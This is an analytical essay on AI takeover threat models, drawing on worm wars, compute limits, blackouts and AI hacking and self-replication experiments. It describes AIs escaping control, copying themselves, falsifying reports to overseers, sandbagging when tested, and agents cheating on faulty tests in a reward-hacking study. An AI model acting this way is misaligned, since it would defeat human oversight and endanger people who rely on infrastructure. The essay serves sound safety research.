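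In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows computers within a week. The true number was probably far higher, since Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million. A week after Blaster appeared, a second worm, Welchia, began removing Blaster from the computers it entered and installing Microsoft's patch. But Welchia also severely slowed systems at Air Canada and several other companies, according to IT Business' *Fear of a white hat*. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, the researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) passed on a report that it had made three quarters of a US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable. He thought this should end the case for "defensive worms". According to Silicon Republic's *'Good worm' sets out to battle Blaster*, Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. Blaster was still infecting new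 machines in August 2004.

The next contest began early in 2004, when new versions of the Netsky worm started removing two other worms, Bagle and MyDoom, whose authors responded with new versions of their own. The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004) reports that within days there was a new MyDoom that Netsky did not disable, and nine new versions of Bagle, some with insults for Netsky's author in the code. DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004) reports that Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old German, told police he had started Netsky to remove the other two worms. His arrest stopped him from writing new versions but did not remove the old ones. Two years later, a version of Netsky was still the most reported virus in the world, according to a count by the security company Sophos published in techpartner.news.

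Hajime competed with Mirai for the same household devices from late 2016. It had no means of attack and closed some of the openings other worms used. Its author sent out a message claiming to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) estimated that it had infected at least tens of thousands of devices. University of Maryland researchers measured a peak of about 95,000 active devices after later additions to the worm. But a restart also wiped out Hajime's protection. According to Symantec, a device might belong to Mirai one day, to Hajime after a restart, and to another worm after the next.

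Mirai's operators also fought among themselves. Its author published the code in September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 separate groups of control servers. The original botnet dominated until early October, but two newer ones had taken its place by the middle of the month. The researchers also grouped the control servers by the attack commands they sent, and found that Mirai botnets had attacked 28 percent of those groups.

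None of these contests had an outright winner. The closest case was when successors displaced the original Mirai, but they then had to share the devices with one another. Being first gave little advantage once the code was public. This fits the earlier point that a rival would gain more from stealing a leader's weights than from the slow spread of ideas.

It is less clear that the same would be true of AIs. The programs in these contests adapted only when their authors changed them, usually over days. Hajime's author, for instance, read a research report on the worm and fixed every fault it listed. An AI might make such changes in minutes, but so might its opponent, and faster adaptation on both sides does not obviously favour either. Adaptation did not guarantee success for people, either. One of the quickest Mirai groups to add new features ranked only 19th of the 33 in size, while the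 largest showed no sign of having changed its program.

The more serious problem with the analogy is that outsiders limited every one of these contests. Police arrested worm authors, companies issued patches, and owners restarted their machines without knowing that anyone was fighting over them. Netsky and Bagle therefore provide very little evidence about how a contest would go for an AI strong enough to resist all of these people. The stakes were also low, because vulnerable machines were plentiful and each was worth a few cents to whoever held it. An author could lose half of them and carry on, but rival AIs would be competing for something much scarcer.

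### Why a hijacked computer is not AI compute

A botnet is good at jobs that split into small independent pieces, such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic. Each machine can do its part without data from the others, so a slow machine doesn't delay the rest.

Running a large AI model is different because it takes a lot of fast memory. The model uses its weights to calculate each word, and they have to be in fast memory when the chip needs them. The model that DeepSeek published in January 2025 has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80, so the model just fits on nine of them. A camera or a home router cannot hold any useful part of it. The largest models may be several times bigger, too big for a standard server with eight chips.

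Several machines can hold a model between them, but then they have to exchange intermediate results for every word. An H100 can pass data to its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes a second. A home connection of 100 megabits a second is about 70,000 times slower. Training is harder still, because the machines have to keep combining what each of them has learned. (Slow links are not an absolute bar. Researchers have trained models of modest size across ordinary internet connections, though with data-centre chips at each end.)

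Mirai's devices were weak even by the standards of botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that most of them searched for new victims at under 250 bytes a second, compared with 1.5 megabytes a second for Slammer's servers. They call the Mirai figure a strict underestimate, but the gap is about 6,000-fold. The number of machines in a botnet is therefore a very poor guide to how much AI an attacker could run on it, and 600,000 hijacked cameras might be less useful for this purpose than a single rack in a data centre.

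The chips that do suit the job are mostly in large, specialised buildings. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in operation as of September, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, Epoch estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Even if an AI took over all of Horinger, it would have far weaker hardware than a rival with Colossus 2.

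Global AI computing power is also growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most of those chips go to companies that already have data centres. An AI outside those companies would have to keep seizing more computing power to keep the same share, whereas the developers' own AIs gain computing power as new chips are delivered.

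Because computing power is concentrated in large data centres, one successful break-in would yield far more of it than any worm has captured. But a data centre has a known owner who can cut the power, staff who watch the machines and customers who complain if their work stops. Conficker caused so little trouble that people forgot about their infections for years, which would not happen with a data centre. This supports Lifland's view that an AI might do better by staying inside its developer, where it can use the chips with the owner's consent.

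Small models keep improving, and a future one that runs on a gaming computer may be more capable than today's best models. That would make ordinary machines more useful to an AI that seized them, but it would help much less against rivals, who could run the same model on far better hardware.

### METR's model of rogue replication

An AI that earned money could pay for computers instead of seizing them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, considers AI agents that nobody controls. These agents earn money, spend it on hardware to run more copies of themselves, and evade attempts to shut them down.

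Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive obstacle that would keep such a population small. They thought it might grow to thousands or even millions of "human equivalents", meaning enough copies to do the work of that many people. If the agents captured 5 percent of the market in one existing kind of online fraud, for example, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The researchers also thought the authorities would probably fail to find most of the hardware. Even so, they were unsure whether replication would be an important threat.

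That doubt is reasonable. Most adults could rent computers and pay the bill, so an AI that can do the same isn't necessarily able to defeat anyone. Testing for replication still made sense, because an AI that can't do these things is unlikely to be much of a danger on its own. Criminals with copies of the same model could also do much of the same harm, and would compete with the rogue agents for the same victims.

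Paying for hardware is another difficulty. A population of AIs that pay their own way grows only if the average copy earns more than its hardware costs, and otherwise shrinks unless somebody subsidises it. This closely parallels Griffioen's finding. Security experts also raised running costs in their reply to Amodei's warning about a botnet. Early copies might do well from easy targets and later ones badly, as victims became more careful and agents competed for the remaining targets. Governments could also put pressure on sellers of AI hardware, since purchases are probably easier to police than crimes. How much easier is disputable, because a great many legitimate customers rent small numbers of AI chips, and stopping them all would be expensive.

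Some developments since 2024 make the model more worrying. Epoch AI estimates, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as many AI agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier. A rogue population with a constant share of that hardware would have grown by the same factor without taking any hardware from others. Agents have also become far more capable, including in tests of self-replication.

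However, neither Anestrand's population nor one of the size that Clymer, Wijk and Barnes thought possible has come to light. They expected such agents to be hard to find, and a few thousand copies could easily escape notice. Millions would be harder to hide because they would need a lot of hardware and, if they were funded by fraud, many victims.

Attention has since moved from downloadable models to the stronger ones inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's May 2026 finding that models at four AI companies were capable of starting "minimal rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without permission on its developer's own computers. Such an AI would not need to rent computers or move its weights across the internet, and it would already be running on the right chips, but its developer could switch the machines off.

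## Whether disrupting infrastructure amounts to controlling it

An AI with plenty of compute would still have to gain control of infrastructure, the fourth of the six steps. No known cyberattack has taken over a whole country's power grid and kept running it. The closest evidence comes from large failures, which show how far a disruption can spread and how people recover.

### How failures spread

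Electricity, communications, cloud services, finance and transport depend on one another. A card payment needs power in the shop, a working connection and a bank's computers, which may be in a cloud company's data centre. During a power cut, the data centre's generators need diesel, which arrives by road from a depot whose pumps run on electricity. Power companies need communications to coordinate their plants and repair crews.

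A cascading failure spreads through a power grid in seconds, because losing one plant changes the voltage or load at others, and their automatic protection may then disconnect them too. It spreads more slowly from the grid to other systems, because batteries and stored fuel keep them running for a while. A phone mast may fail hours after the power goes out, or not at all if the power returns first. A fault in shared software can stop thousands of organisations at once, even if they have no other connection.

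A cascade of failures often does far more damage than the original fault. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, simulated failures in the European grid and counted how many internet exchange sites, where networks pass traffic to one another, would lose power. Losing the most central 5 percent of substations directly cut off only 0.1 percent of these sites. Once the grid broke into islands, the figure rose to between 9 and 52 percent, depending on whether each island could keep running on its own.

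### Three large failures

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the cascade to a combination of faults. At 12:32:57, generators near Granada disconnected. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose, and more plants disconnected, which pushed it higher still. Within 24 seconds the peninsula had separated from the rest of the European grid. Automatic emergency measures cut off some customers but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. The rest of Europe had no disturbance, apart from a small area of France.

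When the power failed in Portugal and Spain, trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately, according to *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk for network engineers. Mobile data lasted about two hours and phone calls about four. Hospitals, airports, the water supply and the core of the internet kept working, although airlines cancelled most flights, according to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish research institute PISM. The grid came back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

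Backup power nearly ran out in some places. The industry standard requires a data centre to store 12 hours of fuel. A Spanish data centre with only that much and no deliveries would have lost power four hours before the grid returned. Deliveries were difficult because petrol stations had no power and tankers were stuck in traffic. At one small data centre in Madrid, staff drained fuel from their own cars to keep its only generator running, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power came back. Hohlfeld, in *When the Lights Went Out*, found that internet traffic at four large exchanges fell by 33 to 70 percent but never stopped. Backup generators failed at one major data centre hours into the blackout, which disrupted internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had.

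On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, put this at less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. But it hit many airlines and other large companies, and CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reports an insurance estimate of more than $5 billion in losses for the Fortune 500, America's largest companies. Within five days of the update, over 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again.

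Russian military intelligence aimed the NotPetya attack of June 2017 at Ukraine, but it spread to companies elsewhere and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists*. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which SecurityWeek reports took ten days. Maersk's chairman said that such a rebuild would normally take six months and that the volume the company handled fell by only 20 percent, according to CIO Dive. Its ships and cranes were undamaged, and its staff coordinated the work by hand. Fortune (2017) reported that all of its port terminals were working again within five days of the attack.

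NotPetya also hurt companies that depended on its direct victims as suppliers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that these customers' losses amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

### Why stopping a system is easier than running it

For several hours on 28 April 2025, nobody controlled the Spanish grid, not even its operators. They regained control by restarting power stations and reconnecting regions, with help from France and Morocco. An AI that had caused the blackout would have had to do the same before it could decide where the power went.

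It would then have to keep doing that work reliably to meet Chin and colleagues' definition of control. A grid must match supply to demand from second to second, which software can do, but somebody also has to deliver fuel, replace burnt-out transformers and clear fallen trees from power lines. The NotPetya attack disrupted Maersk without giving the attackers control of its operations. It erased the data on Maersk's computers, so neither the company nor the attackers could use them to direct its ships.

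These recoveries may be a poor guide to recovery from an AI's attack, because nobody was trying to prevent them. The blackout and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents, and NotPetya's makers did not try to stop Maersk's technicians from restoring its machines. A capable opponent could attack again during the repairs. Sixteen hours was longer than some backup supplies could last, and a blackout of several months might kill a great many people even if nobody gained control of anything.

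An AI might also get much of what it wanted through threats. If it could black out a country at will, it could demand compute or legal protection without operating a power station. In Veld's story, two AIs with little chance of winning a war get three quarters of the universe this way. But the threat would work only if people believed the AI would stop once they gave in, and the same commitment problem makes other bargains difficult. Each demonstration would also help engineers find the weakness it exploited. An AI with only a few attacks that it couldn't repeat would have temporary influence, which is much less than control.

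### Common suppliers and manual systems

A takeover may be easier if most organisations rely on the same few suppliers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running* includes the argument that concentrating critical technology in a few large companies makes outages like CrowdStrike's more dangerous. The company's faulty update affected about as many computers as the Conficker worm, but within hours rather than months, because customers had already given CrowdStrike access.

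The outage showed how many computers one supplier can affect, but a crashed computer can't carry out an attacker's instructions. To control the same machines, an AI would have to keep them working and keep their owners from noticing or objecting. A common supplier can also help the defenders, since it can find the fault and send everyone the repair.

Some simple arithmetic shows why variety matters more for control than for disruption. Suppose a country has ten regional power systems, and an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over any one of them. If all ten are identical, so that whatever works on one works on the rest, the AI has a 50 percent chance of controlling the whole country. If they are all different and the outcomes are independent, its chance of controlling all ten is about 0.1 percent. But its chance of taking over at least one is 99.9 percent. Variety therefore makes complete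 control much harder while making some disruption almost certain. (A superintelligence's successes might not be independent, because an AI able to master one unfamiliar system could probably master another.)

There is some evidence that variety limits the damage. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) reports that during the 2025 blackout, one Portuguese mobile operator with strong backup power held up fairly well while another's service largely collapsed. Crosignani and colleagues' finding about alternative suppliers also supports this.

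Manual operation is a better defence against lasting control than against disruption. In Spain, it made the cascade harder to stop because people had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers the grid's voltage. ENTSO-E found that only about 58 percent of that equipment's capacity was connected just before the collapse, and that operators could not connect the rest in time. People can't act fast enough to stop a failure that takes 24 seconds, but they can often keep essential services going afterwards. Maersk's staff, for example, kept most of its cargo moving without computers for ten days. That protection will weaken if companies automate so thoroughly that nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

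### Whether an AI would destroy what it needs

An AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually replacement, all currently supplied by people. Sceptics of a sudden takeover therefore argue that an AI which destroyed civilisation would also destroy itself. They expect that without human operators, power grids would fail within days and the AI's data centres soon after. This is easy to believe, given the Spanish data centres that nearly ran out of diesel.

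One reply is that an AI could survive on very little. Suppose it is as capable as a brilliant scientist, fits on a single chip and has a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It could collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and its robots could repair one another and build more robots. Solar panels last for about thirty years, so it would have plenty of time to rebuild industry.

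This is possible, but it would be a very slow way to become powerful. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. A typical 400-watt home panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about ten panels and batteries. Matching the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September, would take more than 13 million panels. The example also assumes that an AI of this quality needs only one chip, that robots can already do skilled repairs, and that no people or rival AIs interfere. If a rival kept even one large data centre operating, the AI running on salvaged panels would have far less computing power.

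Most people who expect a takeover don't rely on this example, because they think an AI would keep civilisation running until it no longer needed people. It could get people to do the physical work by hiring, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico also relied on local people. Power station employees already follow instructions from managers they have never met, so an AI that gave orders through a company or a government might not have to change much. But workers can stop cooperating, especially once they learn who they are working for, so the AI would need either to keep its role secret or to have some authority that they accepted.

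The AI could instead wait until robots ran the economy, as the misaligned AI does in *AI 2027*. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to a report by the policy research organisation RAND, says that an AI need not hurry because it would have "billions of years" after humans lost control. That seems right for an AI whose position is already secure. Until then, the AI could be replaced or overtaken, so whether it can safely wait depends largely on how soon robots can mine, build and repair without people.

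People might also hand over control willingly. If companies and armies with AI advisers outcompete those without them, everyone has a reason to delegate more. Some writers model the later stages of this process on Stuxnet rather than on Skynet, the computer that wages open war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while the technicians' screens showed normal readings. Similarly, people might go on supervising an economy through reports that an AI had falsified.

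Stuxnet is better evidence for hidden disruption than for hidden control. It broke machines at one plant but did not run the plant for its makers, and investigators eventually found it. An AI would find it much harder to deceive a whole society, because customers, journalists and rival AIs could compare its false reports with what they saw for themselves. But a voluntary handover would not require deception. People may give an AI authority over infrastructure because it runs the infrastructure well, and honest reports of its success would persuade them to give it more.

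The dependence argument is therefore quite strong against a sudden attack that destroys the economy, at least for now, but weak against a takeover that leaves it intact. The argument also holds only if the AI judges its own needs correctly and wants to go on existing. Even then, the AI's dependence protects people only while it needs them.

### What people could do about it

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI runs on many machines, with "no single plug to pull". Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them. The Center for a New American Security has proposed making AI chips that work only with a valid licence, much like the hardware that governments install in Anestrand's timeline. This would work only if every country with advanced chips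 cooperated.

RAND has studied what could be done if an AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone and quickly:

- It could detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, since buildings shield much of what is inside them. It could badly damage the power grid, and other nuclear states might take it for a first strike and retaliate.
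- It could try to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The internet has no central control and a great many alternative routes, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. The AI would still be there afterwards, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.
- It could release specialised AI tools, either to use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work than the other two, but calls it highly speculative. A tool with enough independence to beat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

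Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster but also disabled parts of a US Navy network, shows the risk of the third option on a small scale. But Vermeer also points out that the defenders would have an important advantage, because they could run their tools in whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. This pessimism applies to an AI that is or soon will be all over the world, poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and can "survive and function without human maintainers". The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do much less harm. These may be enough if the AI still needs large numbers of specialised chips, people know which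 buildings to disconnect, and the owners agree.

An AI that destroys the grid may lose its own power supply. People who destroy the grid with an electromagnetic pulse to stop an AI also lose hospitals, water and the means to organise a defence. Vermeer argues that such an attack makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to respond. An AI with protected robots and its own power supply could be hurt less than the people trying to stop it.

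Officials may also struggle to recognise what is attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises with about 50 participants in total, roughly a third of them current or former government officials. Participants played the American president's senior security advisers and faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

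Before they knew this, the participants could not agree on a response, because they wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible but needed China's help if they had to contain a rogue AI. They rated the government's ability to shut down the affected systems as poor, and many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted manual backups, a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first and a plan made in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended formal plans, regular drills and a dedicated emergency unit. The exercises are good evidence that officials felt unprepared, but not that AI agents could do what they did in the script.

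More resilient infrastructure would help defenders whoever the attacker was. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful paper by RAND researchers, who expect that people can design practical safeguards for infrastructure against a superintelligence. According to the essay, such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect against an AI that obeyed a hostile state or a company seeking power. A model by Shreedhar and colleagues gives some idea of how much careful preparation can help against ordinary threats. In it, an attacker who disables ten substations cuts off 167 internet exchange sites, but only 47 if the operators have first protected the best choice of ten substations. However, this attacker only cuts the power and does not try to win over the operators or repair crews.

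## Experiments on AI hacking, self-copying and conduct towards other AIs

The officials in RAND's exercises faced AI agents that had attacked infrastructure and spread around the world. No laboratory has tested an attack on that scale, but researchers have measured several of the abilities it would require, mostly on simulated networks. They have also begun to study how AI agents treat one another, which could help show whether AIs would fight, join forces or do neither.

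### Breaking into test networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models on hacking tasks and compares them with human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates the longest task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and two newer models then beat that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

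The institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

| Range | What it imitates | Route in | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network, 32 steps | Planted | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, 7 steps | Planted | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
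| Zero Energy | A research company with stronger security | None planted | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026.

Zero Energy, a cyber test range, took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2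 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also did original research to get in, which the institute had never seen in its ranges. Earlier malware such as Mirai and Netsky changed only when its creators rewrote it.

This is strong evidence that AI is acquiring the skills for the first of the six steps, getting compute that nobody gave it. It is much weaker evidence that AI could break into a well-defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. Automatic protection was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.

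The absence of defenders matters a great deal in a long attack. If each step had a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody, an attack of 32 steps would go unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time, even if the attacker made no technical mistakes. Without defenders, Zero Energy provides no evidence on the second step, keeping a machine once its owner wants it back. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute regards the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities. The two models, neither of which is a superintelligence, would probably do better with larger budgets and better tools.

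Results from tests on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for Sol. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not reflect what is difficult for an AI. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But in a separate assessment led by OpenAI's experts, Astra defeated a protection in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

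Cooling Tower comes closest to testing the fourth step because it simulates industrial equipment, but no published range tests whether an AI could keep running a plant while the plant's engineers tried to regain control.

The most useful result on the third step, turning compute into capability, comes from an earlier study by the institute, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It compared seven models on two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in the compute used on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An AI that seized more machines would therefore probably get better at hacking, but doubling its compute would bring only about 30 percent of the gain from a tenfold increase.

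These tests also give a rough measure of the gap between rivals, which matters for the fifth step. According to The Decoder, the best models with public weights match the hacking skill of closed models from four to five months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months at the start of 2025. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to five months means the leader can handle tasks about twice as long. That advantage is closer to the modest leads in the earlier calculations than to the overwhelming ones. The comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, and the AI Security Institute warns that public models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

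### Copying themselves to new machines

The AI Security Institute tests self-copying with RepliBench, a set of 20 simplified tasks. They cover what an AI would need to do to spread without help: get its weights and compute, start a copy there and keep the copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. The institute thought they would probably fail in real conditions, where an AI must complete every step in sequence without being noticed. It had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

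A year later, Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested the whole sequence. It planted security flaws in computers and told AIs to break in and start a working copy of a model, which could then attack the next computer. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports success rates of 19 percent for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 33 percent for a smaller one. In one run, the smaller model spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

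Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, but Palisade had it install Qwen rather than a copy of itself because Claude's weights aren't public. In a real attack of this kind, the second attacker would be Qwen, with Qwen's lower success rate and whatever goals Qwen had. An AI that attacked this way would be spreading another developer's model and might be creating rivals for itself. To copy itself, as the third step requires, it would first have to steal its own weights.

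Palisade's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), covers more than 1,000 experiments. In a version where each new copy had to launch the next attack by itself, 2 of 32 runs with one Qwen model and 1 of 16 with another produced a working copy. For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to produce more than one other on average, which Mirai's descendants failed to do. If 19 percent of attempts succeed, each copy has to make at least six, and if 6 percent succeed, at least 17. The machines in Palisade's experiments also had no real owners who might restart or disconnect them.

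Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies of itself within 12 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Code Red worm's growth slowed when it ran out of vulnerable machines, and computers with both a suitable flaw and a good AI chip are much rarer than the servers it infected.

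In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether an AI could replicate without good chips by testing small models on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights, little more than a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek's, got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with the openly available GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of the year if they keep improving as they have.

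The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments don't show self-replication, because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the tests as a demonstration, but Zhou and Freeman are making a forecast. They say such a program might double only every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would need two months to become a million, whereas the Slammer worm infected nearly everything it could reach in ten minutes. Defenders would have time to react, but they would have no central server to block.

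Household devices that can run an AI would make the first two steps easier than the earlier outbreaks suggest, but they would help little with the third or fifth, since rivals would still have the data centres. The experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate attacks than about an AI running out of control.

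Researchers told the models to do all this, so the results measure ability, not inclination. The institute found no spontaneous attempts, which is somewhat reassuring, but models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and some can underperform on purpose when asked to. A model that recognised a test might behave well only during the test. Successes are harder to fake than failures, but they need checking too. All five models the institute examined for cheating in its hacking tests tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

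### How cheating spreads in a swarm

An AI that ran as a million copies would have to keep them working towards the same end. The largest experiments on how agents influence one another are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. The paper describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Vaid preregistered them all, writing down the design and predictions in advance. Of the agents, 16,129 were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

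Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code solely to pass the test instead of submitting code that failed or reporting the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated.

Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The difference came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

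When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer checked submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

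Vaid suggests two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, which would explain why the label matters so much. The record also shows them code that passes when every honest attempt fails, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels to show what the system had accepted. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings.

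Warnings worked better when they came before the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 82 percent when the cheat had already been accepted. Two warnings reduced cheating more than one. When a single cheat was visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

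Cheating spread more readily than it lasted. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The agents imitated what they saw. They weren't competing for anything, made no agreements and gained nothing by helping one another cheat, so this was neither rivalry nor really an alliance. It has two opposing implications for the third step. A bad habit could spread through a swarm without any plan, so many agents might misbehave together even if hardly any would alone. But an AI that relied on its copies to stay loyal would have the same problem as Vaid's honest agents, since copies with identical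 weights behaved differently depending on what they had read.

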